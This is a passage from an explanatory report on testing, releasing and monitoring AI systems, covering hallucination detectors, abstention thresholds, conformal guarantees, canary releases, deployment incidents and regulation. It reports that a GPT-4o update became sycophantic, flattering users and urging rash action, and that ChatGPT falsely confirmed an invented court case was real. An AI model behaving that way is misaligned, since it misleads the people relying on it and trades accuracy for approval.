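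The two comparisons also have different results for RAGTruth, the dataset behind the column on retrieved text. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that all the methods they tested scored between 43% and 57% on it, no better than chance. They used experts' labels, whereas in the benchmark GPT-4o-mini labeled new answers from the models being tested. This could explain some of the difference, but neither study resolves it. The benchmark doesn't include claim checking against retrieved sources, so it can't show whether that method is worth its extra cost.

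### Choosing which answers to release

A risk score is useful only with a threshold above which the system abstains. To choose one, a team needs a calibration set of questions with known answers that it didn't use to train the detector. Suppose the team sorts the system's answers to 1,000 such questions by risk score, lowest first. The first 400 contain 20 errors, the first 600 contain 60, and all 1,000 contain 300. To keep errors to 10% of the answers the system releases, the team sets the threshold at the 600th answer's score. Coverage, the share of questions the system answers, is then 60%. A limit of 5% would reduce it to 40%.

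Phillips and colleagues set thresholds in this way and checked the results on new questions. When Ministral 8B answered biomedical questions, entropy-based methods missed strict error-rate targets by a wide margin. They couldn't separate confident errors from correct answers, so lowering the threshold didn't remove those errors. Combining entropy with a probe brought the error rate closer to the target. A good AUROC can hide this problem because it averages over all thresholds, while a cautious team uses only the lowest-risk answers.

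Selective answering can also discard many useful answers. Obeso and colleagues stopped Llama 3.3 70B whenever their probe gave a token too high a score. On SimpleQA, reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

In October 2026, Terven and colleagues compared selecting a model's answers with training the model itself to abstain. They used a rescaled version of Kalai and colleagues' confidence targets, with 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for an error and 0 for an abstention. They tested thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 with Qwen3-14B. The basic filter used the model's own estimate that its answer was true, adjusted on 500 calibration questions. The learned selector was a separately trained copy of the model that judged whether an answer was correct. They also trained the answering model in four ways with reinforcement learning, and the table shows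 the one with the best score:

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: errors among answers | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: errors among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Basic filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the basic filter and made fewer errors. Most of the gain in coverage came at the stricter threshold, where the basic filter released only two of 2,000 answers. Giving the basic filter the selector's training labels made almost no difference, so the improvement came from learning a better way to judge answers.

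The results for reinforcement learning were inconclusive because they varied too much between training runs. Terven and colleagues point to one difficulty with the method, which compares several responses to the same question and rewards those that score above the others. If none of the responses is an abstention, a higher t lowers every score by the same amount, so the comparison doesn't change and the model learns nothing from the higher threshold. The twelve reinforcement learning runs took 23.7 hours in total and the three selector runs took 1.9 hours, but the training procedures differ too much for a fair comparison of these times.

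On NQ-Open, the selector and the other methods all scored worse than abstaining on every question. The selector still ranked answers better than the basic filter did, but its probabilities, calibrated on TriviaQA, were too high for the new questions.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal prediction is a way to choose a threshold that comes with a mathematical guarantee. For a multiple-choice question, it returns a set of options, such as A and C, and guarantees that the set contains the right one at least, say, 90% of the time. With 99 calibration questions, it works like this:

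1. For each question, calculate a score for the right option, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave it.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.8.
3. For a new question, include every option with a score of 0.8 or less, which means a probability of at least 20%.

If the new question comes from the same source as the others, the score of its correct option is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when all the scores are sorted together. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which puts it within the threshold. In general, for n calibration questions and a permitted miss rate α, the threshold is the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉th smallest calibration score.

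The guarantee holds even for a poor model, which needs larger sets. But it applies only to the average success rate across all questions. If one question in ten is in Welsh, a system that succeeds on 95% of its English questions and 45% of its Welsh ones will still reach 90% overall.

Open-ended answers have no fixed list of options, so researchers have adapted the method to decide when a system should decline to answer. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) points out that some methods limit the chance that the system both answers and is wrong. If that limit is 5% and the system answers only 10% of questions, half of its answers could be wrong. That paper and *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) instead aim to limit the share of errors among the answers users receive.

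All of this depends on exchangeability, the condition that calibration cases and future cases could swap places without changing the probabilities. New kinds of questions can break this condition, and so can a change in how a company runs the model. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the models and the type of questions the same. They changed only the temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, and the quantisation, which saves memory by storing parameters less precisely. They tested eight small models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, aiming for sets that contained the right answer 90% of the time. The sets did so 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those used in calibration, but the average fell to 63.9% when they differed.

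One remedy is to calibrate under every setting the company might use and adopt the highest threshold. This restores the guarantee for those settings but makes the sets larger. It doesn't help if users start asking different questions.

### Whether human review catches the rest

A common arrangement is to release low-risk answers automatically and send the others to a person, which leaves confident errors unchecked. At Terven and colleagues' rates, the selector would release 309 answers to 1,000 TriviaQA questions, and about 45 of them would be wrong. Some of the released answers therefore need checking too.

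People can correct mistakes by automatic graders. Terven and colleagues had a person review 150 responses after the main experiment. The automatic grader had accepted only answers that matched the reference wording, and the reviewer judged 40 of the supposed errors to be correct. However, ChatGPT had proposed the labels, and the only reviewer may have accepted some of its mistakes. Reviewers who search for evidence themselves also disagree with some automatic checks. In Obeso and colleagues' study, one such reviewer agreed with the web-search labels on 84% of 50 details.

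Reviewing a finished answer that someone else will use is harder, because the reviewer usually has no reference answer. A confident error that gets past a detector may also seem plausible to a person. Doctors' review did little to correct the American health algorithm, and some British investigators misunderstood what a face match meant. Reviewers of a model's answers are more likely to notice an error if they have the sources and time to read them.

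The detector studies compare risk scores with labels, so they don't show how much readers trust a confident answer or whether a warning changes their minds. A team can measure this by adding known errors to its reviewers' normal work, some worded confidently and others cautiously. If reviewers catch 80% of the cautiously worded errors but only 50% of confidently worded ones that are equally hard to spot, they are relying too much on tone.

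## Staged release, monitoring and the failures found in use

Detectors check one answer at a time, and pre-release tests use questions that the team has chosen or collected. Neither shows how a new version will behave once everyone uses it, so many teams release it in stages and keep measuring it afterwards.

### Shadow runs, canary releases and rollback

In a shadow run, the new version receives live requests alongside the old one, but users see only the old version's answers. The team stores and compares both sets of answers, which tests the new version on real questions without its mistakes misleading anyone. This takes roughly twice the computation, and the team has to disable any actions the new version can take, or an agent might send every email twice. A shadow run also can't show how people react to the new version. In a chat, the user's second message responds to the old version's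 first answer, so from then on the new version is continuing the old version's conversation.

A canary release, named after the birds miners used to warn them of gas, gives the new version to a small share of users. The team should pick these users at random and compare them with users who keep the old version over the same days, so that holidays and news events affect both groups equally.

A small share of users can still mean a lot of checking. Suppose the old version gets 1% of answers wrong, and the team wants to notice if the new one gets 1.5% wrong. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size. The number of checked answers it needs for each version is

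n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. This gives about 7,700 answers per version. At five minutes an answer, the comparison would take almost 1,300 hours of work. A rise from 1% to 3% needs only about 765 answers per version. For a group that sends 2% of the requests, a random sample would need 385,000 answers per version to include 7,700 from that group, so it is better to sample the group separately.

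Because checking outputs is expensive, teams often rely on cheap signals such as thumbs-down clicks, repeated questions and abandoned conversations. These are plentiful, but they measure satisfaction rather than accuracy, so they can miss errors that users don't recognize, such as an invented birthday given to someone who doesn't know the real one.

If the new version turns out to be worse, a rollback returns everyone to the old one. This works quickly only if the team has kept the old model along with its prompts, settings and code. It also helps to decide in advance which results will trigger a rollback. A rollback can't undo what people have already done with wrong answers.

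### Monitoring when the right answer comes late or never

Teams sometimes have to wait a long time to check whether a model's predictions were right. A hospital usually learns within days whether a patient has developed a serious infection, but a lender may wait a year to find out whether a borrower repays. The team can store each prediction and compare it with the outcome later, but if a lender's model starts to drift in January, the errors may not show until the following January. The lender also never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so its repayment records cover only people the model favoured.

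For most chatbot answers, no outcome ever arrives, and the team has to combine several weaker measurements:

| What the team measures | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Requests, such as their language and length | New kinds of users, or a broken data feed | A change in the right answer to the same question |
| Answers, such as the share of refusals | A sudden change in the model's behaviour | A steady stream of confident errors |
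| Complaints and corrections | Errors that users recognise | Errors that users believe |
| A fixed set of questions with known answers, asked every day | A change in the model or the servers | A change in what users ask |
| A random sample of answers that experts check | The error rate in real use | Rare errors and small increases |

The first measurement uses the same comparisons as data validation before release. It can miss answers that become wrong when the law changes. If a tax rate goes up on 1 April, people may ask about it in the same words as on 31 March, and the model may answer in the same words. Every measurement of requests and answers will then stay the same, even though the answers are now wrong. Only a check against a current source would show the error.

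Monitoring can also raise false alarms. During a World Cup, users ask many more questions about football, which changes the mix of requests without necessarily making any answer worse. A shift in requests is a reason to check some answers, but it doesn't prove that the error rate has risen.

### When a provider changes the model

A company that builds a product on someone else's model can also find that the model has changed. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the paper as first published, the model's accuracy at testing whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

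Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that these tests measured behaviour, meaning what a model tends to do, rather than capability, meaning what it is able to do. All the numbers in the first test were prime. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried numbers that weren't, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither had much ability to lose. The programming score fell largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Chen and colleagues had tried to run the marks along with the code and had not checked whether the code itself was correct.

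Some problems remain despite the reply. Chen and colleagues later added 500 numbers that weren't prime and still found a fall in accuracy, from 84% to 51%, which they partly attributed to the model no longer following an instruction to reason step by step. Software that fed GPT-4's answers straight into another program would also have broken in June, whatever the model was capable of. Both versions are long out of date, but it is still sound practice to use a fixed, dated version where the provider offers one, and to rerun one's own tests before moving to the next.

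### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, and the model became noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update had been through.

OpenAI had run the new version on its test sets for mathematics, programming, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It had also run an A/B test, a canary release that compares two versions, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the internal experts who had talked to the model said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were concerned about its tone and style, and the hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. None of the release tests measured sycophancy,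 although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used its hallucination tests mainly to track progress.

The company gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to a few experts' impressions, and went ahead with the release. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday they started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

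OpenAI's early explanation is that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone combined to do harm. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

If this is right, it also helps explain why the A/B test didn't reveal the problem. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers and patterns of use, which reflect much the same approval that the new reward had trained the model to win. A larger A/B test of the same kind would have measured that approval more precisely, but probably led to the same conclusion. Only the experts noticed anything wrong, and theirs was the only check that didn't depend on fixed test sets or users' approval.

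Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test results are good. It planned an extra trial phase for some updates, with volunteers to give feedback, and promised to publish known limitations even for small updates. OpenAI didn't state in its account how many conversations the update affected.

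### Anthropic's three faults of August 2025

A few months later, users of Claude started getting worse answers for a different reason. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, traces the problem to the servers and software that run the models. Three faults overlapped:

| Fault | Start | What went wrong | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts | From 4 September |
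| A wrong setting on one type of chip | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters could appear in English answers, and obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| A compiler bug | 25–26 August | The software sometimes dropped the most probable next token | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The compiler bug could make a model write the wrong word even after it had given the right one the highest probability. In December 2024, engineers found a related error and added a workaround. They removed it the following August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, but the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug. Whether that bug appeared depended on unrelated operations and on whether debugging tools were running, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

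Anthropic's normal checks, which include benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and canary groups, didn't catch these faults. The benchmarks didn't show the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Complaints began in early August but looked like the usual variation in feedback. Each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback.

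The routing fault shows how an average can hide a serious problem. At first it affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load between servers sent more requests to the wrong type of server, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had a string of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

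Suppose a fault like this raises the error rate from 1% to 11%, but only for 0.8% of requests. The overall rate then rises from 1% to 1.08%. By the earlier formula, a team would need to check about 250,000 answers from before the fault and as many from after it to detect the rise. If the team compared the two types of server, about 85 answers from each would be enough. But it would have to record which server handled each request and think to compare the two types.

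Anthropic responded with tests that better distinguish working from broken software, and decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users. It added a check for unexpected characters, replaced the approximate method behind the compiler bug with an exact but slightly less efficient one, and began work on tools for investigating complaints without giving up privacy. It also asked users to keep reporting bad answers. More thorough testing of the model before release would not have caught these faults, because they arose later and outside the model.

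### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic, which makes hospital records software, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital.

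The sepsis model's AUROC was 0.63. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only 843 of the 6,971 stays with an alert (12%) involved sepsis. The model was meant to help doctors act sooner, but of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 who hadn't received antibiotics in time.

Epic had reported better results for its sepsis prediction tool. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but it defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan researchers considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. The American health algorithm had a similar problem with the outcome it was built to predict.

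The model also used antibiotics as an input, which is a form of leakage. Doctors order antibiotics once they suspect an infection, so the score could rise because of a suspicion that the model was supposed to anticipate. Results elsewhere ranged from an AUROC of 47% to 83% in the studies that *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train further on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems. The old version kept running in the background, where clinicians couldn't see its scores. The new version did better at every site, with AUROCs of 82% to 92% against 65% to 84%, but the results still differed a lot between sites:

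| Version 2 | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 82% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

A hospital that copied its threshold from another could therefore catch far more or far fewer cases than it expected. The last row also matters because the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before the model could give a usable score. They did so because the model is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 60% of the remaining cases is only 42% of all cases.

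These figures count each patient once, but staff can receive several alerts about the same patient. Wong and colleagues also looked at individual predictions and found that staff would have had to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that occurred within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce their number but wouldn't make them more accurate.

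Alerts can also change the data used to judge them. Under the definition in this study, a patient counts as having sepsis only if someone has ordered antibiotics and a test for infection. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, and the patient then counts as a sepsis case that the model seems to have predicted. Wong and colleagues think the effect was small, because sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version.

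A shadow run, in which clinicians don't see the model's scores, avoids the problem. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) did one for *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, storing the second version's scores for 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals between March and August 2024. For the same patients, the model's AUROC was 85%, 89% or 94%, depending on which of three common definitions of sepsis was used. Weekly measurements showed no drift, but the run lasted less than six months.

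The shadow run also gave the hospitals a realistic idea of the workload. At one possible threshold, the model caught 82.4% of cases under the definition the hospitals had trained it on, and staff would have had to assess about nine patients to find each one. The model performed worse where it would have been most useful. Under the same definition, the AUROC was 89% overall but 75% when Dutta and colleagues used only predictions from before a doctor ordered a lactate test, an early sign that the doctor suspects sepsis. It was also 75% among patients who entered hospital through the emergency department. The overall figure was higher partly because many patients went home the same day and were easy to tell apart from those with sepsis.

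Neither 2026 study shows whether the alerts save lives. A product can also stay in use after poor results. By Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

### A hospital record assistant

Hospitals now also use language models to summarise patients' records. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports on an August 2026 preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues, who evaluated an Epic tool in a group of seven hospitals. They collected 706 summaries and built a detector that splits each one into single facts and checks for hallucinations. Across 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 facts, or about seven in a typical summary.

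This figure depends on the detector's accuracy. The researchers compared the detector with doctors' judgements on only five summaries, containing 295 facts, and it agreed with the doctors on all but nine (96.95%). If its error rate were the same on the other summaries, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 15%, depending on whether the errors were false alarms or misses. The small sample makes the uncertainty larger than that. Yesil Science calls all the flagged facts fabricated, but an automatic flag can't establish that.

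*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues that found a much lower rate. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences in notes written by language models and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. They judged 44% of these serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. The two rates aren't comparable because one is per sentence and the other per fact, a sentence may contain several facts, and the systems, tasks and checkers were different. The preprint's summary doesn't give the number of flagged facts that could have harmed a patient.

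Bodanki and colleagues also found that the tool used an average of 5.8% of the notes available for each patient. Hospital notes often repeat each other, so the share alone doesn't show how much important information was missing. When the tool summarised the same record twice, the two summaries had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. Summaries that differ could both be accurate but include different details, and a doctor who reads one can't know what the other would have included.

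Users' opinions would have been a poor guide to how the tool performed. In a survey, 97.8% of clinicians found it easy to use, but only 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little checking, and 45.3% expected it to make their work more efficient.

### Invented citations in courts and consultancy reports

Lawyers were among the first professionals to get into trouble over hallucinations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a claim against an airline, two New York lawyers submitted a brief citing several court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had said yes. A search of an ordinary legal database would have shown within minutes that the decisions did not exist. In June 2023, the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

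Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with hallucinated material, most of it invented citations. The database passed 500 cases in 2025. The cases come from many countries and involve both professional lawyers and people who represented themselves.

Consultancies have also delivered reports containing false citations. In 2025, the Australian government published a report on its welfare compliance system that it had commissioned from Deloitte for about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that didn't exist. Deloitte's corrected version removed them, along with an invented quotation from a court judgment, and disclosed that the firm had used GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee but maintained that the findings and recommendations were unaffected. Later that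 year, journalists in Canada found false citations in a health workforce plan that Deloitte had written for Newfoundland and Labrador.

These cases prove that invented citations can pass through a professional firm's review, but they don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings or reports people wrote with the help of AI. The count also depends on how carefully readers check citations. An opposing lawyer has a strong reason to look up every citation in a brief, while most consultancy reports have no such reader. Charlotin's database leaves out errors that no court noticed, including those that someone corrected first.

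The number of court cases involving invented citations can rise while the technology improves. If courts find 500 cases in a year with a million AI-assisted filings, and 1,000 in a year with three million, the count doubles but the rate falls from 0.05% to 0.03%. Something like this may be happening, since the leading models now rarely invent a citation and far more people use them. Counting cases is still useful for learning which errors get past reviewers. It also suggests having a program or a person look up every reference before the document goes out.

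### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed general rules on testing. The strictest apply to high-risk systems, which include many of those for hiring, credit, education and policing, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For these systems:

- Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. Developers have to examine the data for biases that could affect people's safety or rights.
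- The system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and the instructions for use must state that level and how the developer measured it.
- The developer must test the system before release against measures and thresholds that it has set in advance.
- After release, the developer must follow a monitoring plan and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. Organisations that use the system have to monitor it too.

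The Act sets no maximum error rate, so what counts as appropriate depends largely on regulators and technical standards. An ordinary chatbot is usually not a high-risk system, and no article limits how often it may hallucinate. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties to evaluate them and report serious incidents, but these duties mainly concern large-scale risks.

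The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Commission proposed the delay mainly because the technical standards that developers need for compliance weren't ready.

In the United States, the strongest duties apply to medical devices, which can include software. Before selling a device of moderate or high risk, a manufacturer generally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For most AI devices, the manufacturer gets it by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which doesn't always require a trial with patients. Afterwards, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may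 have contributed to, usually within 30 days, and malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again.

A major change to a medical device normally needs a new authorisation, which is awkward for manufacturers that want to retrain a model. Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a plan for changes in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, the regression tests each new version is legally required to pass, and what the manufacturer will do if a version fails.

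A 2016 law exempts some hospital software that supports doctors' decisions from these rules, provided that the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. Programs that analyse medical images don't qualify. Hospitals have to decide for themselves whether to run a local test like the one in Michigan on exempt programs.
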